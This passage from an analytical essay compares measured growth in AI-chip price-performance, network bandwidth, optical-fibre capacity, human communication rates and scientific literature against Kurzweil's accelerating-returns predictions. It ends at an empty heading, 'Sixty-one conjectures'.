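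These figures are estimates and press reports, and they disagree even about the recent past. Live in the Future shows the cost still falling by 27% with the 3-nanometre generation, which is hard to reconcile with Shah's flat line. I would not conclude that transistors are definitely getting more expensive, but the latest step has clearly not brought the large savings that earlier ones did.

AI chips have kept improving, partly through design. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the improvement to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network, do more useful arithmetic per transistor. This resembles the "cleverness" that Moore thought in 1975 was nearly exhausted, although he was writing only about how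 densely components could be packed.

Chip prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100 in Epoch's data, partly because Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, while H100 buyers also pay Nvidia's margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar could jump without any advance in technology.

### Kurzweil's formula against today's chips

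In 2001 Kurzweil fitted this double exponential to his machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 10^9.4 (about 2.5 billion) for 2000, with a doubling time of about 14 months. It gives 10^16.0 for 2023 and 10^17.0 for the start of 2026, when computing per dollar should be doubling every ten and a half months.

AI chips are the right hardware for the test because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 on assume neural-network calculations. He expected these to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations, especially on partly analogue circuits, which suggests that they would use low precision. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought an average of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by 8 gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers for $1,000. The formula's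 value for the start of 2026 is about 630 times higher.

| Hardware, late 2025 | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Formula's value is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 2,900 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 7.7 × 10¹³ | 1,400 |
| Average of AI chips sold | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 630 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 310 |
| TPU v6e, at Google's cost | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 250 |

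Two corrections roughly cancel out. US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so if Kurzweil meant dollars of that time, his $1,000 would buy almost twice as much hardware as the table assumes. But chip makers count the multiplication and the addition for one neural connection as two operations, where he would presumably count one calculation. The remaining simplifications favour him. The speeds are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach, and the prices cover only the chip, whereas he priced whole computers.

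His prediction for the human brain was off by a similar margin. He expected $1,000 to buy the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. In early 2023, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 7 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations per second, roughly 1/290 of the target. By the end of 2025, it bought about 1/115 of the target. If performance per dollar keeps growing at 49% a year, it will reach his figure around 2037 or 2038, with a range of 2035 to 2041 based on Epoch's confidence interval. His later, lower estimate of 10¹⁶ for the brain would make the date less than two years earlier.

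Errors in the brain estimate matter more when growth is slower than he expected. A factor of 290 takes about seven years to make up at the rate his formula gives for 2023, but fourteen years at the measured rate.

So the double exponential did not hold. According to the formula, computing per dollar should have risen tenfold between the start of 2023 and the start of 2026, but it rose about 2.5-fold. The 11,200-fold gain since 2005 that Kurzweil reports in his 2024 book also falls short, at about a twentieth of what his formula gives for 2005 to 2023.

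Kurzweil was closer to the truth about one technology taking over from another. In *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002), he was confident that "the acceleration of computing will survive" the end of Moore's law. Growth continued after Dennard scaling ended and CPU prices stalled, because buyers moved to GPUs and other specialised chips, but it did not keep accelerating. He had expected three-dimensional circuitry to take over instead, and GPUs improved more slowly after 2015 than before.

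Price-performance, or computing per constant dollar, is the fairest hardware measure to compare with communication, knowledge and intelligence. It has a true zero, an eighty-year record and a direct connection to Kurzweil's argument. Transistor counts measure only an input to computing performance, and clock speeds stopped rising two decades ago. Price-performance currently grows about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years and increasing 54-fold per decade. From 1945 to 2006, it grew by an average of about 60% a year. Neither figure accounts for the growing number of researchers needed to sustain this growth.

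## Communication capacity of networks and of people

Communication can be measured in bits per second, whether by telephone line, television or human speech. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Researchers can use this unit to check Kurzweil's 2001 remark that communications technology was growing even more explosively than computing, and to compare what networks carry with what people can say and take in.

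### The world's information capacity, 1986–2007

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) describes an inventory of 60 technologies, from books and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones, compiled from more than 1,100 sources. For each type of device, Hilbert and López multiplied the number in use by its average performance, then added up the results separately for storage, communication and computation.

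The number of bits a photograph or song takes up depends heavily on how well software compresses it. Hilbert and López therefore converted all content into "optimally compressed" bits, the number it would need with the best compression methods of 2007. Hilbert estimates in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by …* (2014) that compression alone let the same telecommunications equipment send about three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986. Compression removes repetition within a film, but Hilbert and López still count every copy of the film that reaches a screen.

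The inventory's storage and computing figures are maximums, which assume that every disk is full and every computer runs all day. Its communication figures cover only what people actually sent or received. Hilbert (2015) reports in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* that radios and televisions received 1.9 zettabytes (1.9 × 10²¹ bytes) in 2007, and would have received about eight times as much, 15.9 zettabytes, if they had been on all the time.

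The table gives the yearly growth rates from Hilbert's 2014 breakdown, with the doubling times and total increases that follow from them.

| Capacity | 1986–93 | 1993–2000 | 2000–07 | 1986–2007 | Doubling time, 1986–2007 | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% | 1.5 years | 22,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 8% | 25% | 56% | 28% | 2.8 years | 175-fold |
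| Storage | 29% | 19% | 28% | 25.5% | 3.1 years | 119-fold |
| Broadcasting | 7.5% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 9.8 years | 4.4-fold |

When Hilbert and López first published the inventory in 2011, they gave slightly lower rates for computing, storage and broadcasting (58%, 23% and 6%), which people usually quote. In both versions, doubling times range from about a year and a half to about a decade or more. Computers and televisions use the same kinds of electronic components, yet the world's capacity to compute grew about 5,000 times as much as its capacity to broadcast.

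Telephones and the internet carried less than 3% of all the bits that people communicated in 2007, and television carried most of the rest. Two-way and one-way communication together grew by only about 7% a year, close to the 6% growth of the world economy over the same period. The growth rate of communication therefore depends heavily on whether it includes television.

The telecommunication row gives Kurzweil his best support. Its growth rate rose from each period to the next, as a double exponential requires, and by 2000–07 it matched that of general-purpose computing. Part of the rise came from the shift from analogue to digital. The digital share of telecommunication grew from 20% in 1986 to 98% in 2000, so the slow-growing analogue telephone network had less and less effect on the average. But the growth rate of digital telecommunication alone also rose, from 29% a year in the first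 period to 56% in the last.

Hilbert splits that 56% into three factors. The number of digital subscriptions grew by 15.8% a year, the hardware capacity of each by 18.5%, and the gain from compression was 13.9%:

1.158 × 1.185 × 1.139 = 1.56

Two of these factors have limits. Subscriptions in developed countries were already levelling off at two or three per person, and no software can compress a message to less than the information it contains. Long-run growth therefore has to come from the hardware or from new kinds of users.

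More capacity does not mean that people take in proportionally more information. Hilbert's 2015 review cites an estimate that, between 1980 and 2008, the hours Americans spent on information outside work grew by 2.6% a year (doubling every 27 years) and the bytes they consumed grew by 5.4% a year (doubling every 13 years). The review's figures for 2007 imply that the internet carried about 0.5% of what subscribers' advertised connection speeds would have allowed.

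### International bandwidth since 2008

The inventory ends in 2007. TeleGeography, a market research firm that surveys network operators, has a narrower series that runs to the present. It covers international internet bandwidth, which is the capacity of the internet links between countries. Cablefax reports the figures for 2008 and 2012. Data Centre Solutions reports those for 2022 in *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*, and Brodsky (2026) reports the latest in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*. A terabit per second (Tbps or Tb/s) is a trillion bits per second.

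| Year | Bandwidth | Growth that year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | 68% | 1.3 years |
| 2012 | 77 Tbps | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 2022 | 997 Tbps | 28% | 2.8 years |
| 2026 | 2,259 Tbps | 23% | 3.3 years |

The growth rate has fallen by two-thirds since 2008 and may still be falling slowly. Brodsky, who works for TeleGeography, writes that the pace has now levelled out, and his figures fit that description, since growth in 2026 was 23%, the same as the average for the past four years. But growth also looked level in 2022, when it was 28% and the four-year average was 29%, and then it fell. Four years at 23% is little more than one doubling, which is too short a record to tell a constant rate from a slowly declining one.

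A second TeleGeography series, which includes the private networks that companies such as Google and Meta use to bypass the public internet, gives more reason for doubt. Mauldin (2025), in *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps*, reports that content and cloud companies accounted for almost three-quarters of the 6,400 Tbps in use at the end of 2024. Growth in this broader series fell from 45% in 2020 to 29% in 2024. The pandemic probably inflated the first figure, but Mauldin describes a slowdown that has lasted several years. The move to private networks may therefore explain some of the slowing on the public internet, but growth in the total has slowed too. Bandwidth seems to have grown exponentially at a rate that has repeatedly fallen and may, on the public internet, have settled at 23%.

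Bandwidth growth seems to have slowed too early to fit a logistic curve, on which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used. Bandwidth in 2012 was only 3.4% of today's level, so it had used at most 3.4% of any ceiling, and its growth rate should have been almost unchanged. By then, the rate had dropped from 68% to 40% in four years.

The slowdown came mostly from demand. Cablefax mentions slower growth in broadband subscribers in mature markets, and the storage of popular videos close to viewers, so that a film crosses the ocean once instead of thousands of times. Operators also had spare capacity. In 2022, international links ran at 26% of capacity on average and 45% at peak times.

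Communication and computing look more alike if we compare prices. Between 2019 and 2022, the price of a 100-gigabit connection in seven major hub cities fell by 25% a year, and the price of a 10-gigabit connection fell by 16%. Each year, a dollar therefore bought 33% more capacity on the 100-gigabit connection and 19% more on the 10-gigabit one. Over roughly the same period, computing per dollar on graphics chips grew by 21% a year. These are prices at network hubs, not what households pay, but they suggest that much of the difference between computing and communication comes from how much of each people buy.

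### The limit inside a fibre

The capacity of a single optical fibre grew about ten-million-fold after companies first installed fibres in the 1970s, according to an article in Communications of the ACM from around 2016. That is about 23 doublings in forty years, or one every 21 months, which is slightly faster than Moore's law. The technology journalist Jeff Hecht proposed calling this trend "Keck's law", after Donald Keck, whose work at the glassmaker Corning helped make fibres transparent enough to use.

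As with computing, a succession of inventions produced the smooth curve, which is the pattern Kurzweil expects. Engineers first made the glass clearer and switched the lasers on and off faster. In the 1990s they began sending many wavelengths of light through the same fibre, each with its own data. Around 2010 they adopted "coherent" transmission, which encodes several bits at once in the strength and timing of the light wave.

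A theorem limits how long it can continue. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories showed that the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data without errors is

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the signal occupies, in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise.

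Capacity is proportional to the bandwidth B but grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 1,023, each hertz carries 10 bits per second. Doubling the signal power raises this to almost 11 bits, and doubling it again to almost 12. Reaching 20 bits would require a ratio of about a million, so a thousandfold increase in power would only double the capacity. If engineers doubled the power every year, capacity would eventually grow linearly.

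Glass fibre adds to the problem because intense light changes how the fibre transmits it. René-Jean Essiambre of Bell Laboratories explained in the Communications of the ACM article that the resulting distortions act like noise, and beyond a certain power they cancel the benefit of a stronger signal. He and his colleagues had calculated the limit for particular networks and found that modern systems were already quite close to it.

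The other way to raise capacity is to use more frequencies. Commercial systems use up to about 10 terahertz of bandwidth, in two ranges of infrared light called the C and L bands. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) puts the limit of an ordinary fibre in these bands at about 100 Tb/s. Its researchers and their partners have since exceeded that rate by adding neighbouring bands, as they report in NICT's *World Record 402 Tb/s Transmission in a Standard Commercially Available Optical Fiber* (2024), *Novel Transmission Technique Enables World Record 430 Tb/s* (2025) and *World Record* (2026).

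| Experiment | Distance | Frequencies used | Data rate | Bits per second per hertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 50 km | 37.6 THz | 402 Tb/s | 10.7 |
| October 2025 | 10 km | 30.1 THz | 430 Tb/s | 14.3 |
| March 2026 | 39 km | 42.4 THz | 450 Tb/s | 10.6 |

The data rates are for ideal error correction. With existing codes, the 2024 experiment reached 378 Tb/s. The 2026 result is closest to practical use because the team sent the signal through fibre already in the ground in London, with its joints and old repairs.

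The record rose by 12% in two years, or about 6% a year. The last column shows that progress is slow because the team carried no more data per hertz in the third experiment than in the first, and gained only by using a wider range of frequencies. In 2025 they used a fibre with a wider core, in which light of shorter wavelengths can travel in three separate patterns, each carrying its own data. This raised the average data rate per hertz, but only by fitting several channels into one fibre.

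Little unused spectrum is left, since the 2024 experiment already used all the main bands that glass transmits well. Going from 100 to 450 Tb/s takes just over two doublings, which would have taken less than four years at the rate of Keck's law. Long distances also reduce the rate. GlobeNewswire's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026) describes a Japanese experiment that used three bands to send slightly more than 100 Tb/s over that distance, the same as the limit for two bands over shorter links.

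Some companies are replacing the glass core with air. David Richardson of the University of Southampton estimated in the Communications of the ACM article that a thousandfold cut in distortion would raise capacity only about threefold, again because of the logarithm. Hollow fibres have improved since then. Franco's *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km* describes a trial in which the Chinese manufacturer YOFC says it achieved that rate over that distance without an amplifier along the way.

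Air also shortens the delay, because light travels about 1.5 times as fast through it as through glass. That is almost the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, so switching from glass to air can cut the delay between two cities by a factor of about 1.5, and almost no further reduction is possible on the same route.

### Adding cores and fibres

Engineers can still send more data by building more channels side by side. *Ultra-fast fiber sets global speed record* (Jacobs) reports that NICT and Sumitomo Electric sent 1,020 Tb/s over 1,808 km through a 19-core fibre of standard thickness. In 2026 a Chinese team claimed 3,200 Tb/s over 10.3 km of 24-core fibre. *Chinese engineers push fiber to 3.2 Pbps on commercial hardware* (Mediasat, 2026) reports that this is more than all the world's international internet bandwidth, and that laboratory experiments with less practical equipment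 have reached 5,290 Tb/s.

These totals come more from the number of cores than from the speed of each. The Japanese fibre carried 54 Tb/s per core and the Chinese one 133 Tb/s. Chip makers also turned to adding cores when clock speeds stalled, but networks adapt to parallel channels more easily than computers adapt to parallel processing, because a thousand people watching different films don't need one very fast channel.

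Operators can keep adding parallel channels with no obvious limit, but doing so takes more equipment than adding wavelengths did. Sending more wavelengths through an existing fibre let them carry more data with much of the same equipment, while a second fibre needs its own amplifiers. Andrew Ellis of Aston University said that each new generation of equipment had brought four times the performance for twice the energy. He found it hard to see how the industry could sustain that once it had to duplicate fibres and components. Multicore fibres may save money by sharing amplifiers, but when the Communications of the ACM article appeared, nobody knew whether they would be cheaper than separate fibres.

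Even within one network, the parts improve at different rates. *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (Optics & Photonics News, 2015) puts the historical growth of the data rate on a single wavelength at about 20% a year. The speed of routers, the computers that direct traffic, grew by 40% to 60% a year because it depends on the speed of microchips. This mismatch was one reason engineers needed parallel channels.

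### How fast people communicate

Hilbert and López left unaided human communication out of their inventory because they assumed it had hardly changed for millennia. Direct measurements of speech show rates that vary surprisingly little between languages, but they cannot test the assumption over such a long period.

Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. They multiplied the number of syllables speakers produce per second by the average information in a syllable, which is higher when syllables are harder to predict. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that the rates are similar because faster languages pack fewer bits into each syllable. Eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, for example, convey as much as five at 8 bits each.

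A listener who follows the conversation can predict much of what comes next, so the words tell them less than this. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, measured the effect with a large language model and recordings of English conversations. For each word w, the model estimated the probability of that word given the context C, which covered more than half a minute of speech. The information in the word is then

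−log₂ p(w|C)

A word that the model predicts with certainty conveys no information, and one with a probability of 1 in 16 conveys 4 bits. The average over about 55,000 stretches of twelve words was 4.04 bits per word, or 13.2 bits per second. More than a tenth of the words conveyed less than half a bit each.

The estimates of 39 and 13 bits therefore differ mostly because the researchers took different amounts of context into account. Bergey and DeDeo's 13-bit figure would be too high if people predict each other better than the model does, for example because they can see each other's gestures, and too low if the model predicts better than a distracted listener. Bergey and DeDeo also stress that 13 bits is an average for casual talk, not the most that speech can convey.

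Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, extended the comparison to human behaviour in general and estimated its rate at about 10 bits per second. For typing, they multiplied the characters per second by the information per character. English text is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit, so a very fast typist who produces ten characters a second conveys about 10 bits per second. A similar calculation works for a Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements. Identifying one of them takes 65 bits, so someone who memorizes the cube in six seconds absorbs about 11 bits per second.

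Zheng and Meister contrast this with about a billion bits per second arriving at the senses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* sets out the calculation for one eye, in which 6 million colour-sensitive cells each produce about 270 bits per second. Much of this is lost before it leaves the eye. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate of only about ten million bits per second for the optic nerve. The gap between input and behaviour is huge on either figure, but its size depends on where researchers measure the input.

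The estimate of 10 bits is more controversial, because it depends on what counts as output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines the quantity as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person resolves each second. When someone types, the choice of key counts because it changes the outcome, but the exact path the finger takes to that key does not. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. In their view, this control occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes.

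This seems a good objection to the claim that the whole brain runs at 10 bits per second. It matters less for communication, which doesn't rely on the unconscious adjustments that keep people upright. For the deliberate exchange of ideas, the figures of 10 and 13 bits agree well, even though they come from different methods.

Some technology entrepreneurs hope to raise the rate by connecting brains directly to computers. *Thinking Slowly*, an article from Zheng and Meister's own university, Caltech, concludes that people would still communicate at 10 bits per second through such an interface. It argues that typing, speaking and memorizing involve different muscles and senses but have similar rates, so the bottleneck probably lies in the thinking they share. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* is more cautious because all the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies on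 tasks with a fixed interface. Those measurements don't show what a brain with a different output could do. More electrodes would pick up more signals, but the brain might not make its next decision any sooner.

An interface could most help people whose bodies clearly limit their communication. For someone who cannot speak or move, even 10 bits per second would be an enormous gain. For everyone else, the benefit depends on how much time they now lose between deciding what to say and saying it, and nobody has shown that this step could keep doubling in speed.

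Networks have long had far more capacity than human speech requires. If all eight billion people talked at once at 13 bits per second, their words, ideally compressed, would total about 0.1 Tb/s. A single ordinary fibre could carry nearly a thousand times as much, and the world's international internet links about 20,000 times as much. Most of the growth in bandwidth therefore serves pictures, video and traffic between machines. People can now reach far more listeners and choose from far more speakers, but they still talk and listen at about the same speed as before.

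### Exchange between AI systems

How fast a language model writes depends on its chips, so its speed can increase as computing hardware improves. If a model writes 100 words a second and each word conveys 4 bits, as Bergey and DeDeo found for conversation, it would convey about 400 bits per second, thirty times as much as a human speaker. A link of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second could carry the uncompressed text of about 200,000 such models, so the network does not limit them. The models also have to process what they receive, and two copies of the same model may convey less to each other per word, because each can predict much of what the other will write.

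The larger difference is in how skills spread. A trained model is a long list of numbers, and anyone with the file and the chips to run it has all of the model's abilities. A model with a trillion numbers of 4 bits each takes up 4 × 10¹² bits. According to Brodsky, most buyers of international network connections now need ports of 100 gigabits per second, and one of these could transfer the file in 40 seconds.

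People have no such file to send. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound on what a brain can store of about 5 bits for each of about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Reading out that much at 10 bits per second would take 1.6 million years. The same network port could transfer it in under an hour and a half, if there were any way to extract it. People have to teach each other instead, and the learner has to rebuild the skill through practice.

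Copying creates no new knowledge, because it gives the recipient exactly what the sender already had. Merging the skills of two models that learned different things is harder, because adding or averaging their parameters does not generally combine what they can do. The advantage of copying also does not keep growing exponentially with bandwidth. Going from years of training a person to 40 seconds of copying a file is an enormous change, but cutting the 40 seconds to 20 would make little difference.

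## The volume of scientific literature and the knowledge in it

Researchers have mostly measured the growth of human knowledge by counting scientific papers. This count has a true zero and a record going back to the first scientific journals in 1665. The number of papers has grown roughly exponentially, though far more slowly than computing. It is much less clear whether the knowledge in them has grown at the same rate, because nobody agrees on a unit for it.

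### Journals and papers

Derek de Solla Price made the best-known early counts of scientific literature. He found about ten scientific journals in the middle of the eighteenth century, a hundred at the start of the nineteenth, a thousand by its middle and ten thousand by 1900, which means the number doubled about every fifteen years. He included journals that had closed, so fewer were in print at any one time. He gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years for science as a whole, measured by papers or by people.

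Price expected this growth to end. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he noted that the number of scientists and engineers in America had grown by five orders of magnitude, to a couple of percent of the labour force. Growth by two more orders of magnitude would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. This matches his growth rate, since a number that doubles every 10 to 15 years grows a hundredfold in 66 to 100 years.

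*Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) quotes this passage and concludes that continued growth has proved Price wrong. That seems premature, because the century in his prediction runs until 2063 and a logistic curve keeps rising long after its percentage growth rate starts to fall. The OECD's *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, by the information scientist Staša Milojević, finds such a fall in the Web of Science, a large database of journals. The number of papers doubled every nine years from the end of the Second World War until the mid-1970s, and has doubled every fifteen years since.

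| What the count covers | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals founded (Price) | 1750–1900 | 4.7% | 15 |
| Papers in the Web of Science (OECD) | 1945 to mid-1970s | 8.0% | 9 |
| Papers in the Web of Science (OECD) | Mid-1970s to 2020 | 4.7% | 15 |
| Papers in the Web of Science (Tijssen and colleagues) | 2000–2021 | 5.5% | 13 |
| All papers to date in a broader collection (Fu and colleagues) | 1970–2000 | 5.3% | 13 |
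| All papers to date in a broader collection (Fu and colleagues) | 2000–2020 | 6.1% | 12 |

The slowdown may partly reflect what the database includes. Peder Olesen Larsen and Markus von Ins compared several databases in 2010 and found no sign that growth had slowed over the previous fifty years, but they found that the Science Citation Index, the core of the Web of Science, was covering a shrinking share of the literature. The last two rows of the table, taken from *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2021), point to a slight acceleration. The collection used in that paper held 13 million papers by the end of 1970, 61 million by 2000 and 198 million by 2020. Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz estimated growth of 8% to 9% a year in a 2015 study that also dated the references in papers. That method misses old work that nobody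 cites any more, so it undercounts early papers and overstates growth.

Most estimates therefore put the doubling time between 9 and 15 years, and it is unclear from the record whether that time is lengthening. All of these estimates imply much slower growth than that of computing. Over forty years, growth of 5.5% a year multiplies the number of papers by about 8.5. Growth of 49% a year, the recent rate for computing per dollar on AI chips, would multiply computing per dollar by about 8.5 million over the same period.

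More money and more people have driven the growth in papers. Tijssen and colleagues find that between 2000 and 2021 the number of papers tripled, spending on university research in 47 countries roughly tripled, and the number of researchers doubled. Papers per researcher rose but levelled off after 2015. China's share of the world's papers rose from under 3% to 18%. These figures imply that the number of papers from the rest of the world grew by about 4.7% a year. A country can join the world's research system only once, and few countries of China's size remain to join, so Price's argument about finite resources still applies even if his date turns out to be wrong.

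### The knowledge-doubling curve

Popular articles and business presentations often show a much steeper curve. In the usual version, human knowledge doubled every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War, now supposedly doubles every 12 or 13 months, and will soon double every 12 hours. Writers generally credit the curve to Buckminster Fuller's book *Critical Path* (1981), and Fu and colleagues also credit him with coining the term "knowledge doubling curve".

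Nobody who repeats the curve explains what quantity doubled between 1800 and 1900, and the best-documented candidate, Price's count of journals, grew about a hundredfold over that century. The 12-hour figure seems to come from *The Toxic Terabyte*, a 2006 IBM white paper, which projected that the world's "information base" would be doubling every 11 hours by 2010. IBM was writing about stored data, and even for data the projection was far too fast. Hilbert and López found that the world's storage capacity grew by 28% a year between 2000 and 2007, doubling in just under three years.

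A doubling every 12 hours is also impossible for anything people have to store. Starting from a single fact, 266 doublings over 133 days would produce more facts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Writers have for decades inferred growth in knowledge from growth in data. *Knowledge does not explode but increases linearly over time* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase "knowledge explosion" in academic writing to 1961, about when "information explosion" appeared. The two phrases were equally common in Google Scholar until 1976. Since 2008 "information explosion" has been more than three times as common, so scholars, at least, seem to have become more careful about which of the two they claim.

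### Papers written with language models

Language models have made papers easier to write, so the number of papers is now a weaker indicator of the work behind them. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words such as "delves" that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts after the release of ChatGPT. They estimated that language models were used on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

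In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues tracked how many preprints (papers posted before peer review) researchers produced before and after they apparently started using a language model. Output rose by about a third on one large preprint server and by more than half on two others. Researchers who adopted the tools may have been about to write more anyway, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase. The study also found that polished prose was no longer a sign of quality. More complex language went with a better chance of later journal publication in papers written without a model, but with a worse chance in papers written with one.

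Some of the new papers are formulaic. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues at the University of Surrey examined papers that use data from NHANES, an American health survey, to report a link between one disease and one other factor. They found about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between January and early October 2024. They suspected that companies selling ready-made papers were using AI to produce them, though the counts alone cannot show this.

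An effect of this kind raises the level of output more than its long-run growth rate, leaving aside papers that AI systems produce on their own. If every scientist began writing a third more papers, output would rise by as much as it normally does in five or six years, then return to its old growth rate unless the tools kept improving. Anyone extrapolating from paper counts in these years would need to separate that jump from the trend.

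### An index of knowledge built from citations

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million American patents from 1976 to 2020 to measure their content. For each year, the study built a citation network, in which every paper is a point and every reference links a paper to an earlier one. It then computed a "knowledge quantification index" (KQI) for the whole network.

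The index is a difference between two entropies. Entropy, in Claude Shannon's sense, is the average number of bits someone needs to identify one item out of a collection. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying knowledge from the perspective of information structurization*, the paper that introduced the index, illustrate it with four items. If the items are unrelated, each needs its own two-bit label: 00, 01, 10 or 11. If they fall into groups, items in a group can share part of their label, much as houses in one district share a postal code, and the average drops to 1.5 bits. The structure has saved half a bit, and that saving is the amount of knowledge:

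K = H¹ − Hᵀ

H¹ is the entropy of the papers treated as separate items, and Hᵀ is their entropy after they are arranged in a tree descending from the works they cite. A paper contributes a lot to K if a large body of later work descends from it and its own sources do not already account for that work. The group connects these two properties to the philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief, using later citations as a proxy for truth and references as a proxy for justification.

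Kang and colleagues removed self-citations and links that ran backwards in time, and started the index in 1920 because citations before then were too sparse. While the number of papers grew exponentially, the index rose almost in a straight line, as did the index for patents, which starts in 1990. Individual disciplines also followed straight lines, but their slopes occasionally changed. These changes were more likely in years when a field produced an unusually disruptive paper, and the group thinks people have mistaken such local bursts for a general explosion of knowledge. Just 9% of papers accounted for 91% of the index.

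The group fitted a straight line and an exponential to the first 70% of each series and used the fits to predict the rest. The straight line predicted better. But the group compared only these two shapes, and Xiangyi Meng, a network scientist outside the group, suggested in Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024) that knowledge may follow a polynomial that only looks nearly linear. A straight line can also fit exponential growth well. In the 2021 version of the work, Fu and colleagues reported that R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, reached 0.95 in 87% of disciplines. A perfect exponential that quadruples over the period studied would have an R² of 0.97.

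### Whether the index could have done anything else

A more serious doubt is that an index built by subtracting something from the entropy of the literature could not grow exponentially for long, however much scientists discovered. *On Quantity and Quality in Human Knowledge* explains that the entropy of a collection sorted into n classes lies between 0 and log₂ n. For 213.7 million papers, each in its own class, the maximum is 27.7 bits. If the number of papers doubles every 13 years, the maximum grows linearly, by one bit every 13 years.

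The formulas in the Methods of Kang and colleagues complicate this objection. Their first entropy is

H¹ = −Σ (r/W) log₂(c/W)

where r is the number of references a paper makes, c is the number of citations it receives and W is the total number of citations. An ordinary entropy would use the same quantity in both places. Because this one mixes two, it can exceed log₂ of the number of papers. The method also splits a paper with several references into fragments, one for each line of descent. If every paper had two references, Fu and colleagues note, a paper in the kth generation would break into 2ᵏ fragments, so there can be far more fragments than papers. The only ceiling that Wang and colleagues prove in their 2023 preprint is that the index cannot outgrow the network itself. An exponential index is therefore possible in principle.

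Rearranging the formula makes it clearer what would produce one. Pick a citation at random and start from the paper it cites. Then follow one of that paper's references, chosen at random, and continue backwards until you reach a paper with no references. The index is the average, over all such walks, of

log₂(W/V) + log₂ d₁ + log₂ d₂ + …

Here V is the number of citations to the starting paper plus its share of the citations to work that builds on it, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the numbers of references in the papers along the way. The first term cannot exceed log₂ W, which is 30.7 bits for the 1.76 billion citations in the data. The rest depends on the number of steps in the walk and the number of references in each paper. If scientists go on citing work that is, say, ten years old on average, each further decade adds about one step to a walk that ends near the beginning of the record. The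 index then rises linearly with time, whatever the papers contain.

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also computed the index for artificial networks with random links, including a version in which popular points received more links. When the number of points grew exponentially, the index grew linearly, as it did for real papers. It grew much faster only in highly regular networks, which look nothing like real citation networks. The group interprets this as evidence of a universal pattern. But the artificial networks contain no knowledge, so the index's linear growth in real papers cannot be used to infer how fast knowledge grew.

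The group's explanation has also changed. In 2021 Fu and colleagues described the growth in papers as polynomial and derived from this that their index would grow linearly. By the same derivation, exponential growth in papers should have made the index accelerate.

The patent data partly answer the objection. According to the preprint, the number of patents grew roughly linearly, and the logarithm of a linearly growing number flattens. If the stock of patents in the database grew linearly from 1976, its logarithm would complete about 64% of its 1990–2020 rise by 2005, the midpoint, so its graph would visibly bend. A straight line for patents therefore means that the index reflects more than the logarithm of the count. Chains of references could still explain the line, because patents that keep citing patents of the same typical age would also produce a straight line.

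Missing data is another weakness, because the index rewards a paper for having no recorded references even if it has some. Wang and colleagues tested the index by checking which works it ranked highest. The top three were a laboratory manual on molecular cloning, an atlas of protein sequences and Shannon's 1948 paper on communication. Wang and colleagues describe all three as groundbreaking, "axiomatic" works that cited nothing, but the first page of Shannon's paper refers to earlier papers by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, which the database evidently missed.

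### Sixty-one conjectures

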